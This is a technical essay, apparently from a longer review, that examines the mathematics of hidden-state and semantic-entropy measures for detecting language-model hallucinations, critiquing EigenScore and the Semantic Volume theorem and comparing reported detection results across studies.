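The effect of this on the score follows from a rule for determinants. *Annealed almost periodic entropy* (Austin, 2026), a pure mathematics paper that uses Gram matrices, states the rule in a general form. The squared volume of a set of vectors equals the squared volume of some of them, multiplied by the squared volume of the others after removing their components in the span of the first group. This generalizes the rule that the area of a parallelogram is base times height.

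To apply it, replace each answer vector except the first with its difference from the first, $y_i - y_1$. Subtracting one column from another leaves the volume unchanged. If $D$ holds the $K-1$ differences, then

$$\det(Y^\top Y) = \det(D^\top D)\times r^2$$

Here $r$ is the length of the part of $y_1$ that is perpendicular to all the differences. This is the distance from the origin to the flat (the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the answer vectors. The factor $\det(D^\top D)$ measures how the answers differ and, apart from a factor of $K$, is the product of the non-zero eigenvalues that a properly centred matrix would have. The factor $r^2$ depends on where the answers lie as a group.

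We can check this with two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$. The squared length of their difference is $2-2\cos\theta$, and the squared distance from the origin to the line through their tips is $(1+\cos\theta)/2$. Their product is $1-\cos^2\theta$, which equals the $\sin^2\theta$ found earlier.

Entropy doesn't depend on $r$. Adding the same vector to every possible answer shifts the whole distribution without changing its entropy, but it can change EigenScore. Two answers 0.2 apart have a squared volume of 0.04 if the line through them passes at a distance of 1 from the origin, and 0.36 if the distance is 3.

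With ten answers, the mean answer probably has little effect on EigenScore's use as a detector, because tripling $r$ adds only about 0.1 to the score in base-10 logarithms, while the gap between identical answers and the threshold is 0.89. It is still a serious problem for the claim that EigenScore is an entropy.

The centring is correct for a different distribution. Suppose we pick one of the 4,096 coordinates at random and list the values that the ten answers have there. The covariance matrix of this random list is $Y^\top Y$ divided by 4,096. $J_d$ subtracts the right means, and ten variables with 4,096 observations usually give a determinant above zero if the answers all differ. If these lists followed a Gaussian distribution, the log-determinant would give their entropy. But the randomness comes from the choice of coordinate, so this entropy measures how well the values in some answers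 predict the values in the others. The calculation doesn't use the probability that the model would give any particular answer.

Software packages handle these details differently. LM-Polygraph is a library of uncertainty measures for language models. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore* follows the published formula, including $J_d$, so it also leaves the mean answer in. It uses natural logarithms, which turn a score of −2.63 into −6.06.

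*OpenHalDet* describes its matrix as a covariance across the sampled answers, with 0.001 added to the diagonal. Standard covariance functions subtract a mean and divide by the number of observations minus one, but it is unclear from the description whether the observations are the answers or the coordinates. If they are the answers, the code subtracts the mean answer, as the entropy formula requires. If they are the coordinates, the code divides the matrix in the published formula by about 4,000 for a model as wide as LLaMA-7B. Adding 0.001 after that division affects the ranking as much as adding about 4 before it, so the regulariser would be much stronger than in LM-Polygraph.

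### Distributions that are not Gaussian

The entropy formula holds only for Gaussian distributions. For any other distribution with the same covariance matrix, it gives an upper bound. To see why, let $f$ be any density and $g$ the Gaussian density with the same mean and covariance. A standard inequality says that

$$-\int f\log f \;\le\; -\int f\log g$$

Since $\log g$ is quadratic in $x$, its average depends only on the mean and covariance, so the right-hand side is the entropy of the Gaussian. A small log-determinant means that the entropy of $x$ is low, but a large one can occur with either high or low entropy.

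The gap can be very large when a distribution has separate peaks. Suppose that a one-dimensional variable lies near +10 or −10 with equal probability, and that each peak is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each peak has an entropy of −3.19 nats, and the choice between the two adds log 2, for a total of −2.49 nats. A single Gaussian with the same variance, about 100, has an entropy of 3.72 nats. The table compares this case with two others that have peaks of the same width.

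| Equally likely peaks | Actual entropy | Entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two, at −10 and +10 | −2.49 | 3.72 |
| Two, at −20 and +20 | −2.49 | 4.41 |
| Eight, evenly spaced from −1 to +1 | −1.11 | 1.00 |

Moving the two peaks further apart raises the Gaussian entropy but doesn't change the actual entropy, because the outcome is no harder to guess. The variable with eight peaks has the highest actual entropy and the lowest Gaussian entropy.

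Answers to factual questions look more like these peaks than like a bell curve. A model asked who said "have you no sense of decency" names Joseph Welch or Joseph McCarthy, with no range of people in between. The vectors have no density, because the same text always gives the same hidden state, apart from rounding, so the distribution consists of separate points, one for each possible answer. If the regulariser didn't blur these points, the differential entropy would be minus infinity, whatever the probabilities of the answers.

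EigenScore does respond to the number of answers, though for a different reason. Suppose that the $K$ samples contain $m$ different texts, which occur $n_1, \dots, n_m$ times, and that $G_m$ is the Gram matrix of their $m$ vectors. If $\alpha$ is much smaller than the other eigenvalues, then

$$K\times\text{EigenScore} \approx (K-m)\log\alpha + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log n_j + \log\det G_m$$

The term with $\alpha$ depends on the number of different texts, the sum depends on how often each one occurs, and $\log\det G_m$ depends on the volume they span. The frequencies have little influence on the score. If ten samples split between the same two texts, a five-to-five split scores only 0.04 higher in base-10 logarithms than a nine-to-one split, while the Shannon entropy is 0.69 nats for the first and 0.33 for the second. A single new text typically adds about 0.2 to the score, as the printed examples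 showed. So EigenScore hardly distinguishes a model that gives two answers equally often from one that gives one of them much more often, a distinction that an entropy should capture.

### Changing the units

Differential entropy also depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying a variable by 100, as in a change from metres to centimetres, adds log 100 to its entropy, although the variable is no less predictable. In $d$ dimensions, multiplying every coordinate by $c$ adds $d\log c$. Shannon entropy doesn't have this problem, because changing units doesn't change the probabilities of a set of answers.

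For Gaussian distributions with invertible covariance matrices, changing the units of a coordinate shifts every question's entropy by the same amount, so the ranking of questions stays the same. Multiplying one coordinate by 3, for instance, adds log 3 to every entropy. But the ranking can change when the answers span only a few of the dimensions. For example, if the answers to one question differ by 0.1 along coordinate A and the answers to another differ by 0.2 along coordinate B, the second question has the larger spread. Multiplying coordinate A by 3 raises the first question's spread to 0.3, which is now larger than the second's.

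This choice of units arises in real models such as LLaMA, whose normalisation steps multiply each coordinate by its own learned weight. A researcher who reads the hidden state after such a step uses different units from one who reads it before. Neither set of units is better justified for measuring the model's uncertainty.

### The theorem in Semantic Volume

Li and colleagues try in more detail to connect volume with entropy, and they use the connection to present their measure, Semantic Volume, as a generalisation of semantic entropy. They take the vectors of 20 sampled answers, each with 1,536 coordinates, and scale them to length 1. They then reduce the vectors to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The score is the log-determinant of the Gram matrix of the reduced vectors. For 20 paraphrases of a possibly ambiguous question,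 they keep ten dimensions instead.

Their Theorem 1 starts from unscaled vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, centred on the vector $\bar x$ of the original text. It claims that in high dimensions the log-determinant for the scaled vectors $v_i$ equals the differential entropy plus a constant:

$$\log\det(V^\top V) \approx h(X) + C$$

Theorem 2 also shows that a detector based on Semantic Volume makes essentially the same decisions as one based on the entropy, because a constant difference between the two measures only moves the threshold.

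One assumption looks doubtful. In the experiments, the model generates the original answer at temperature 0 and the samples at temperature 1. If the samples split evenly between two names, the mean of their hidden states lies between the two, while the original answer is one of the names.

The proof first estimates the length of the vectors, so that it can replace each $v_i$ with $x_i$ divided by a common length. It gives the expected squared length as $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$, the sum of the variances, which is right only if the mean is zero. With a mean of $\bar x$, the expected squared length is $\|\bar x\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$. The missing term, $\|\bar x\|^2$, is usually the larger one, because similar answers have vectors that are close together compared with their length. If $\|\bar x\|^2$ is 1 and $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$ is 0.05, the proof divides by 0.22 instead of 1.02,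 and the "unit" vectors have a length of about 4.6.

Dividing by this common length produces an extra term, and the proof writes

$$\log\det(V^\top V) \approx \log\det\big(\tfrac1n X^\top X\big) + n\log\frac{n}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma}$$

It then treats the extra term as a constant and drops it. A supporting lemma shows that the detector's decisions don't change when the same shift applies to every question. But $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the answers to one question, so $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$ varies from question to question, and the lemma doesn't apply. If the spread rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the dropped term falls by 20 × log 50, or about 78.

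This is large enough to cancel the effect the theorem is meant to establish. If the variance is the same in all 20 dimensions, the same increase in spread also raises $\log\det\Sigma$ by 78. The two match because, with a mean of zero, doubling every $x_i$ raises the entropy by 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, but leaves the scaled vectors, and therefore any function of them, unchanged.

The next steps replace $\frac1n X^\top X$, which has a row for each answer, with $\frac1n XX^\top$, which has a row for each dimension. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. However, the log-determinant of the first is finite only if there are no more answers than dimensions, and the proof later uses the inverse of the second, which exists only if there are at least as many answers as dimensions. Both conditions hold only when the two numbers are equal, as with 20 answers in 20 dimensions. With 20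 paraphrases in ten dimensions, at least ten eigenvalues of the answer-sized matrix are zero before the regulariser is added. Each adds log 10⁻¹⁰ to the measure, but this term is constant and does no harm.

The proof also treats the covariance of the samples as if it were the true covariance $\Sigma$. This becomes accurate when there are many more samples than dimensions, but the approximation for the vector lengths needs many dimensions. For 20 Gaussian points in 20 dimensions around a known mean, the log-determinant of the sample covariance is on average 21.6 below the true value. This average shortfall is the same for every $\Sigma$, so it doesn't affect how the questions rank. The remaining random error has a standard deviation of 3.4, which is about the effect of a 9% change in spread along every direction. Twenty samples are too few for the limit in the proof but may be enough to compare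 questions if the vectors are Gaussian.

Finally, $XX^\top$ is computed without subtracting the mean $\bar x$. Once a sign error in the proof is corrected, the mean contributes $\log(1+\bar x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar x)$. The proof treats this term as a constant too, although both $\bar x$ and $\Sigma$ depend on the question. The term plays the same role as the distance $r$ in EigenScore.

With the mean restored and nothing dropped that varies between questions, the approximation for $n=d$ becomes

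$$\log\det(V^\top V) \approx \log\det\Sigma + \log(1+\bar x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar x) - n\log\big(\|\bar x\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma\big) + C$$

The table shows how each term changes when $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$ rises from 0.01 to 0.5, with equal variance in 20 dimensions and $\|\bar x\|$ = 1.

| Term | Length as in the proof | Length including the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant of Σ | +78.2 | +78.2 |
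| Contribution of the mean | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Scaling to length 1 | −78.2 | −7.9 |
| Total | −3.9 | +66.4 |

If the proof kept the term it drops, it would predict that Semantic Volume falls slightly as the answers spread out. The corrected version predicts a large rise, so correcting the mistake about length helps the measure. But the total still isn't the entropy plus a constant, because the two smaller terms depend on the question. They could reverse the order of two questions with similar entropies.

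Li and colleagues published a later version of the paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It restates both theorems unchanged and refers to the longer version for the proofs. It also repeats a slip in the statement of Theorem 1, which defines $x_i$ as $v_i$ divided by its length, when $v_i$ should be $x_i$ divided by its length.

### Testing whether the vectors are Gaussian

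Li and colleagues did test the Gaussian assumption. For each set of vectors, they computed the squared Mahalanobis distance of every point from the mean:

$$D_i^2 = (x_i-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean $\mu$ in units of standard deviation, so a step along a direction of low variance counts for more. If the data are Gaussian and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are known, the squared distances follow a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. The researchers estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the same points, sorted the distances and compared them with the chi-square distribution using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit. $R^2$ exceeded 0.8 for 90.5% of the sets of paraphrases and 71.4% of the sets of answers. The researchers call this strong empirical support, but note that the distributions are not perfectly Gaussian and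 that the theory is mainly an aid to interpretation.

The test has too few points to show much. Its description doesn't give sample sizes, but the main experiments have two points per dimension for paraphrases and one per dimension for answers. With 20 answers in 20 dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute for the inverse puts all 20 points at the same squared distance, 18.05, whatever distribution they came from, as long as they span 19 directions. The results for answers therefore presumably come from a different setting.

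The squared Mahalanobis distances of twenty paraphrases in ten dimensions vary, but estimating $\Sigma$ from so few points makes them vary less. Even if the data were Gaussian, the distances would have a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 4.5 for the chi-square distribution used as the reference.

A threshold of 0.8 may also be easy to pass. Li and colleagues describe $R^2$ as coming from a linear regression between two sorted lists, which tend to match well because both rise from start to finish. In a similar comparison, even a uniform distribution fits a one-dimensional Gaussian with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The formula in their paper is stricter because it compares the values directly, without fitting a line. Whichever they used, more than a quarter of the answer sets fail the test, and a hallucination detector has to score answers.

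### A measure of dispersion

A more limited claim about EigenScore does hold. If $\bar y$ is the mean of the adjusted answer vectors, the large matrix splits into three parts:

$$YY^\top + \alpha I_d = \alpha I_d + K\,\bar y\bar y^\top + \sum_{i=1}^{K}(y_i-\bar y)(y_i-\bar y)^\top$$

If all the answers move away from their mean by the same factor, the sum grows and the other parts stay the same. No eigenvalue falls, so the score rises. This holds for any shape of distribution and any number of dimensions. For ten different answers, doubling every distance from the mean raises the score by up to 0.54 in base-10 logarithms. EigenScore is therefore a monotone measure of dispersion in this sense. When two sets of answers spread in different directions, which one scores higher depends on the regulariser and the units.

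The word "entropy" can still be useful as an analogy. Austin calls the log-determinant of a Gram matrix its "log-determinant entropy" and compares a set of vectors to a set of random variables. Several rules of entropy also hold for log-determinants. For example, the joint entropy of two groups of variables is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and the log-determinant for two groups of vectors together is at most the sum of their separate log-determinants. Austin warns that log-determinants, like differential entropy, can be negative or minus infinity.

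The analogy also fails in a way that makes scores from different numbers of samples incomparable. Adding another discrete variable never lowers a joint Shannon entropy, but adding another vector can lower the log-determinant. The change is twice the logarithm of the new vector's distance from the span of the others, which is negative whenever that distance is below 1. Semantic Volume uses vectors of length 1 and doesn't divide by their number, so without the reduction in dimensions an extra answer could raise the score only negligibly, if at all, and a nearly repeated answer would lower it sharply.

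Austin also relates log-determinants to volume. There are many ways to place $k$ vectors in $n$-dimensional space so that their inner products are close to those in a given Gram matrix $Q$. As $n$ grows, the volume of this set of arrangements, relative to that of $k$ unit balls, behaves roughly like $(\det Q)^n$. A high log-determinant therefore means that many arrangements have close to those lengths and angles. This connects log-determinants to entropy, but it counts arrangements of vectors and doesn't involve the probabilities a language model gives its answers. Interpreting EigenScore as a measure of uncertainty therefore still depends on the argument that models give different answers when they are unsure.

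## The link to semantic entropy

When a model gives the same year in six different wordings, its answer vectors spread out even though its uncertainty about the year is very low. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring disagreement between meanings, and it needs no hidden states. Several papers argue that the spread of answer vectors approximates semantic entropy. If they are right, a spread score measures uncertainty about meaning, and this doesn't require the vectors to be Gaussian.

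### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the measure. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and take the Shannon entropy of the totals.

The second step relies on entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. A smaller language model, DeBERTa, classifies whether each answer entails the other. Its input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement that could entail anything. Kuhn and colleagues checked its classifications against 300 hand-labelled generations and found that 92.7% were correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

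Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two answers, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", no two answers would share a meaning, and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

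In general, with $p(c)$ for the total probability of meaning $c$,

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

Nobody can list every meaning a model might express, so the sum has to be estimated from the samples. The estimator printed in the 2023 paper averages $-\log p(c)$ over the groups with equal weight. Taken literally, this gives a higher value for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 (1.20) than for an even split (0.69), although the even split is more uncertain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) weights each group by its probability, which gives 0.33 and 0.69.

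They also propose a discrete version for models that don't reveal their probabilities. It replaces $p(c)$ with the fraction of samples in the group. If $K$ answers fall into groups of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_m$, then

$$\text{discrete semantic entropy} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{n_j}{K}\log\frac{n_j}{K}$$

The discrete version performed about as well as the other version in their tests. Across 30 combinations of question sets and models from the Llama 2 generation, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. This is good evidence that variation in wording is mostly noise for a hallucination detector.

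However, grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a hallucination.

Semantic entropy is also limited by sampling from only one model. Farquhar and colleagues restrict their claims to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and exclude confident errors. They don't try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy from the standard theory of uncertainty in classification and classes it as aleatoric. So even a spread score that matched semantic entropy perfectly would not distinguish missing knowledge from a question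 with several right answers.

### An exact match in the ideal case

Suppose an encoder, a model that turns answers into vectors, responds only to meaning. Answers with the same meaning get the same vector of length 1, and answers with different meanings get vectors at right angles. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) proves that the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are then the sizes of the groups of answers that share a meaning.

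The proof is short. List the answers group by group. The inner product of two answers is 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so the Gram matrix consists of square blocks of ones along the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else. For groups of two and one, it is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of such a matrix are those of its blocks. Multiplying an $n$-by-$n$ block of ones by a vector of $n$ ones gives a vector whose entries all equal $n$, so $n$ is an eigenvalue. Multiplying the block by any vector whose entries sum to zero gives zero, so the other $n-1$ eigenvalues are zero. The Gram matrix therefore has eigenvalues $n_1, \dots, n_m$ and $K-m$ zeros.

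The eigenvalues sum to $K$, so their shares are $n_j/K$, and the matrix entropy is exactly the discrete semantic entropy.

This result depends on leaving the mean answer in the matrix. If the mean is subtracted, any split between two meanings leaves a single non-zero eigenvalue, so the matrix entropy is zero whether the split is five-to-five or nine-to-one. The Gaussian argument for EigenScore instead requires a covariance matrix with the mean removed, but the matrix EigenScore uses is closer to the one required for the link to semantic entropy.

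*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a matching result with a different method. It builds a table of similarities between answers, called a kernel, scales the kernel so that its diagonal sums to one, and computes the matrix entropy. The paper proves that for any grouping of the answers, there is a kernel whose matrix entropy equals the semantic entropy. This kernel is also made of blocks. In the block for a group of $n_j$ answers with total probability $p_j$, every entry is $p_j/n_j$, and the only non-zero eigenvalue is $p_j$. When $p_j = n_j/K$, the kernel is the ideal Gram matrix divided by $K$.

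The theorem says that such a kernel exists, but their best detector uses another one. An entailment model compares each pair of answers in both directions and awards 1 point for entailment, half a point for a neutral relation and nothing for a contradiction. The total, between 0 and 2, becomes the strength of a link between the two answers. A formula for the flow of heat through a network then turns the links into similarities:

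$$\text{kernel} = e^{-tL}$$

Here $L$ is a matrix built from the links, and $t$ controls how far similarity spreads along them. At one of the suggested settings, $t = 0.3$, ten answers that all entail one another have an entropy of 0.15 instead of 0, and an even split between two contradictory groups has 1.37 instead of 0.69. The working method is therefore related to semantic entropy but not equal to it. It also uses no hidden states, so its performance is evidence for comparing answers by degrees of similarity, but not evidence that hidden states contain special information.

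### Shares and counts

EigenScore and effective rank use the same eigenvalues as matrix entropy but combine them differently, so neither equals semantic entropy even in the ideal case. The table gives the values for ten answers. The EigenScore column uses natural logarithms and the usual regulariser of 0.001, and omits the small adjustment that EigenScore makes to each vector.

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | Effective rank | EigenScore |
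|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −5.99 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.325 | 1.75 | −5.31 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.693 | 2 | −5.20 |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 0.639 | 2.63 | −4.63 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.303 | 10 | 0.00 |

The singular values for the nine-to-one split are 3 and 1, the square roots of the group sizes. Effective rank therefore gives the stray answer a share of a quarter instead of a tenth, which is why it rises to 1.75 for one stray answer and only to 2 for an even split.

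EigenScore goes further in the same direction. In the earlier examples it depended mostly on the number of different texts, and in the ideal case it depends mostly on the number of distinct meanings. One answer with a different meaning raises it by 0.68, and dividing the answers evenly between the two meanings adds only another 0.10.

Because of this difference, the measures can rank two questions in opposite orders. If a model divides its answers to one question evenly between two names, and answers another with the same name eight times and two other names once each, semantic entropy is higher for the first question. EigenScore and effective rank are higher for the second.

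Counting meanings also makes the score noisier. If a model gives its most likely answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will contain at least one other answer about 65% of the time. EigenScore is −5.99 when they don't and at least −5.31 when they do, even though the model is the same. One stray answer also raises semantic entropy, but only 47% of the way from full agreement to an even split, compared with 87% for EigenScore. A count might still be a useful warning sign. Stray answers may be rare when the model's most likely answer is correct, in which case the number of meanings would separate right from wrong answers about as well as the share of samples with each meaning does.

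### Errors in the vectors

Real encoders only approximate the ideal one. Hoche and colleagues (2025) limit how far the eigenvalues can move as a result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the cosine between any two answers. The real and ideal Gram matrices agree on the diagonal, where every entry is 1, and each of the other $K(K-1)$ entries differs by at most $\varepsilon$. The square root of the sum of the squared differences is therefore at most $\sqrt{K(K-1)}\,\varepsilon$. By Weyl's inequality, a standard result about eigenvalues, none of them can move by more than this:

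$$|\lambda_i - \lambda_i^{*}| \le \sqrt{K(K-1)}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the real matrix and $\lambda_i^{*}$ is the corresponding group size. For ten answers the factor is about 9.5, so an error of 0.1 in the cosines can move an eigenvalue by up to 0.95. This is small compared with a group size of nine, but almost as large as a group size of one.

The same error affects the scores very differently. If every pair among ten paraphrases of one answer has a cosine of 0.9 instead of 1, the eigenvalues are 9.1 and nine values of 0.1, instead of 10 and nine zeros. Matrix entropy rises from 0 to 0.50. EigenScore rises from −5.99 to −1.84, which is about its value for seven unrelated meanings in the ideal case. It rises this much because the logarithm magnifies changes in eigenvalues that should be zero.

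Hoche and colleagues (2025) conclude that fixed formulas based on the eigenvalues can be unreliable. They train a classifier on the full list of eigenvalues to predict whether the answers are correct. Across their main tests, it had an average AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.757 for discrete semantic entropy. The eigenvalues seem to contain information that the entropy formula misses. However, some of the gain may come from the labelled examples, since a trained classifier can learn which patterns tend to go with errors in a particular dataset.

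### Variation within a meaning

Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, replace the ideal case with a more realistic one, in which each meaning has a cloud of vectors instead of a single vector. Their detector is for models that process images, audio or video as well as text. It adds a log-determinant of the answer vectors to a measure based on the answers' probabilities. To explain the first part, they split the total covariance matrix of the answer vectors in two:

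$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The first term is the average covariance inside the clouds, which comes from differences in wording and detail. The second is the covariance of the clouds' centres, which comes from differences in meaning. Lau and colleagues prove that if $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ grows in at least one direction and shrinks in none, the regularised determinant of the total covariance can't fall. They conclude that volume rises as the meanings of a model's answers move further apart.

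The proof also works with the two terms exchanged. If the meanings stay the same and the paraphrases become more varied, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ grows and the determinant again can't fall. In one dimension, two equally likely meanings at −1 and +1, each with a variance of 0.04, have a total variance of 1.04. A single meaning with a variance of 1.04 has the same total, so a score based only on the total can't distinguish disagreement from paraphrase.

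The detector also differs from the theorem in that it leaves the mean in its matrix and scales every vector to length 1. The eigenvalues of that matrix always have the same sum, so one can rise only if another falls. As the vectors of two equally likely answers move apart, the distance between them grows until they point in opposite directions, but the area they span peaks at a right angle and then shrinks to zero. This probably makes little difference in practice because even contradictory answers tend to have vectors at small angles, where area and distance rise together.

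The second part of the UMPIRE score is still affected by paraphrase. It averages $1-p_i$ over the samples, where $p_i$ is the probability of the exact text of answer $i$. This estimates the chance that two sampled texts differ. Lau and colleagues prove that the chance that their meanings differ can't be greater, since texts with different meanings must be different texts. A low value therefore shows that one meaning dominates, but a high value may only show that the model has many ways to say the same thing.

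Li and colleagues argue that semantic entropy discards the differences among answers that share a meaning, while their measure, Semantic Volume, captures all the variation and is therefore more comprehensive. They could be right. One answer may include a detail that another leaves out, or hedge where another is definite, and such differences might show that the model is unsure of part of the answer.

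Their main evidence is the TriviaQA test described earlier, in which Semantic Volume had an AUROC of 79.7% and semantic entropy 73.9%. When the methods had to label each answer as correct or hallucinated, Semantic Volume was right 72.4% of the time and semantic entropy 63.8%. The gap is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show how much measuring variation within a meaning helps, because the two methods differ in how they compare answers as well as in how they combine the comparisons. Semantic Volume compares vectors from a sentence encoder with 1.5 billion parameters, whereas semantic entropy relies on judgements of entailment, so some of the advantage may come from the encoder.

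The labels may also favour a score that responds to wording. The test counted an answer as a hallucination if its word overlap with the reference answer was too low, so a correct answer in unusual or long-winded phrasing could count as wrong. Questions that tend to get long answers probably also produce more variation in wording. Differences in wording between answers that mean the same thing could then predict the labels without predicting factual errors.

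Kernel Language Entropy offers different evidence on the value of finer comparisons. With Llama 2 70B Chat, Nikitin and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 0.77 and 0.62 for semantic entropy. With Falcon 40B on Natural Questions, Kernel Language Entropy scored 0.76 and semantic entropy 0.78, but across 60 combinations of models and datasets, Kernel Language Entropy won more often than the other methods.

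But this result supports a different correction from the one Li and colleagues propose. Kernel Language Entropy mainly lowers the uncertainty when separate groups are close in meaning. For example, semantic entropy treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as unrelated if the entailment model classified the second as entailing the first but the first as neutral towards the second, while Kernel Language Entropy would give them a link of 1.5 out of 2. Semantic Volume instead raises the uncertainty when answers in the same group differ. The first change could improve a detector even if the second made it worse.

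A direct test would use only questions whose sampled answers all share one meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so it can't rank them. If volume still predicted which answers were wrong, as judged by careful human labels rather than word overlap, then variation within a meaning would be informative in its own right.

### Similar vectors and different facts

The ideal case also requires answers with different meanings to be far apart. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested this by changing only the key fact in correct answers, then measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two versions from a general sentence encoder. The average was 0.91, while the ideal value is 0.

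Hidden states did only slightly better. Their average similarity was 0.87 for contradictory answers that end in the same words, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". A language model uses its hidden states to predict the next token, and the likely next tokens are much the same after either sentence. EigenScore normally uses the last token's vector, so it can underestimate how much such answers differ.

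Vector-based scores can treat contradictions as near-repetitions, while entailment models make the opposite mistake. They gave short and long versions of the same correct answer an average similarity of only 0.29, and a full sentence and the bare name it contained an average of 0.27. Semantic entropy can therefore count paraphrases as different meanings.

A calculation shows how serious the second mistake can be. Suppose one model gives two contradictory answers five times each, wording each answer identically every time, and the cosine between the two answers is 0.91. Suppose another model gives ten paraphrases of one answer, and each pair has a cosine of 0.95.

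| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Matrix entropy | Effective rank | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two contradictory answers, five times each | 0.69 | 0.18 | 1.60 | −5.38 |
| Ten paraphrases of one answer | 0 | 0.28 | 4.65 | −2.45 |

All three vector-based scores are higher for the model whose answers agree. Matrix entropy would rank the two cases correctly only if the paraphrases had a cosine similarity above about 0.97. The value of 0.95 is an assumption, though. A detector only has to rank the cases correctly, so high similarity between contradictory answers is not a problem if paraphrases are much more similar.

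The researchers' main experiment is more convincing because it measures detection directly. They separate each method into a comparison, which measures how similar two answers are, and a formula, which combines all the comparisons into one number. They then keep the formulas and replace the comparison with an encoder they trained. To train it, they sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark them as right or wrong. The encoder reads the question along with each answer, and it learned to place two correct answers to a question close together and a correct and an incorrect one further apart.

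The new comparison improved detection in 120 of 126 settings, which covered seven scores, six models and six datasets. The average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy and from 0.677 to 0.756 for Kernel Language Entropy. A score based on eigenvalue entropy reached 0.759 with the new comparison, up from 0.679 with a general sentence encoder and about 0.64 with hidden states.

Some of the original scores were unusually low. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.577 on TriviaQA, where other studies report 0.74 to 0.79, so the improvement is partly due to a poor starting point. But the new encoder raised it to 0.840, which is also higher than the results in those other studies.

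The experiment also allows a fairer test of grouping than the one in Semantic Volume. When both measures use the new encoder, eigenvalue entropy outperforms semantic entropy by 0.033. This supports the view that sorting answers into strict groups loses some information, but it doesn't show what that information is. Eigenvalue entropy may benefit from real differences between answers with the same meaning, or it may simply avoid the grouping mistakes that occur when a similarity falls just on the wrong side of the threshold.

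The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false when someone asks for a river in France and both "Loire" and "Rhône" are right. It also uses labels for correctness, so the encoder could learn some features typical of wrong answers instead of only how to compare facts. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested the encoder on models and datasets not used in its training, which makes these features less likely to explain the whole gain.

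### Near-ties between detectors

Several studies have tested semantic entropy and the spread scores on the same questions. The first three rows of the table below come from Wang and colleagues, who tested three text-only models and averaged the AUROCs over four datasets. The fourth row comes from Hoche and colleagues (2025), who tested vision-language models, and the fifth from Lau and colleagues, who ran tests with images, audio and video.

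| Models | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Vision-language models | 0.755 | 0.716 | – |
| Image, audio and video models | 0.787 | 0.807 | – |

On the text-only models, the scores are practically tied. Effective rank has the highest average each time, but it leads semantic entropy by at most 0.005. Nikitin and colleagues report a margin of error of about 0.03 for most individual AUROCs. The margin on the difference between two scores is smaller when they are computed from the same samples, because they tend to rise and fall together, but a lead of 0.005 is still weak evidence that one method is better. In the last two rows the gap is larger, and a different method leads in each.

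When detection is equally good, EigenScore or effective rank is preferable to semantic entropy for anyone who has access to the hidden states. Computing either one takes almost no time once the answers exist, while semantic entropy needs a second model to compare the answers.

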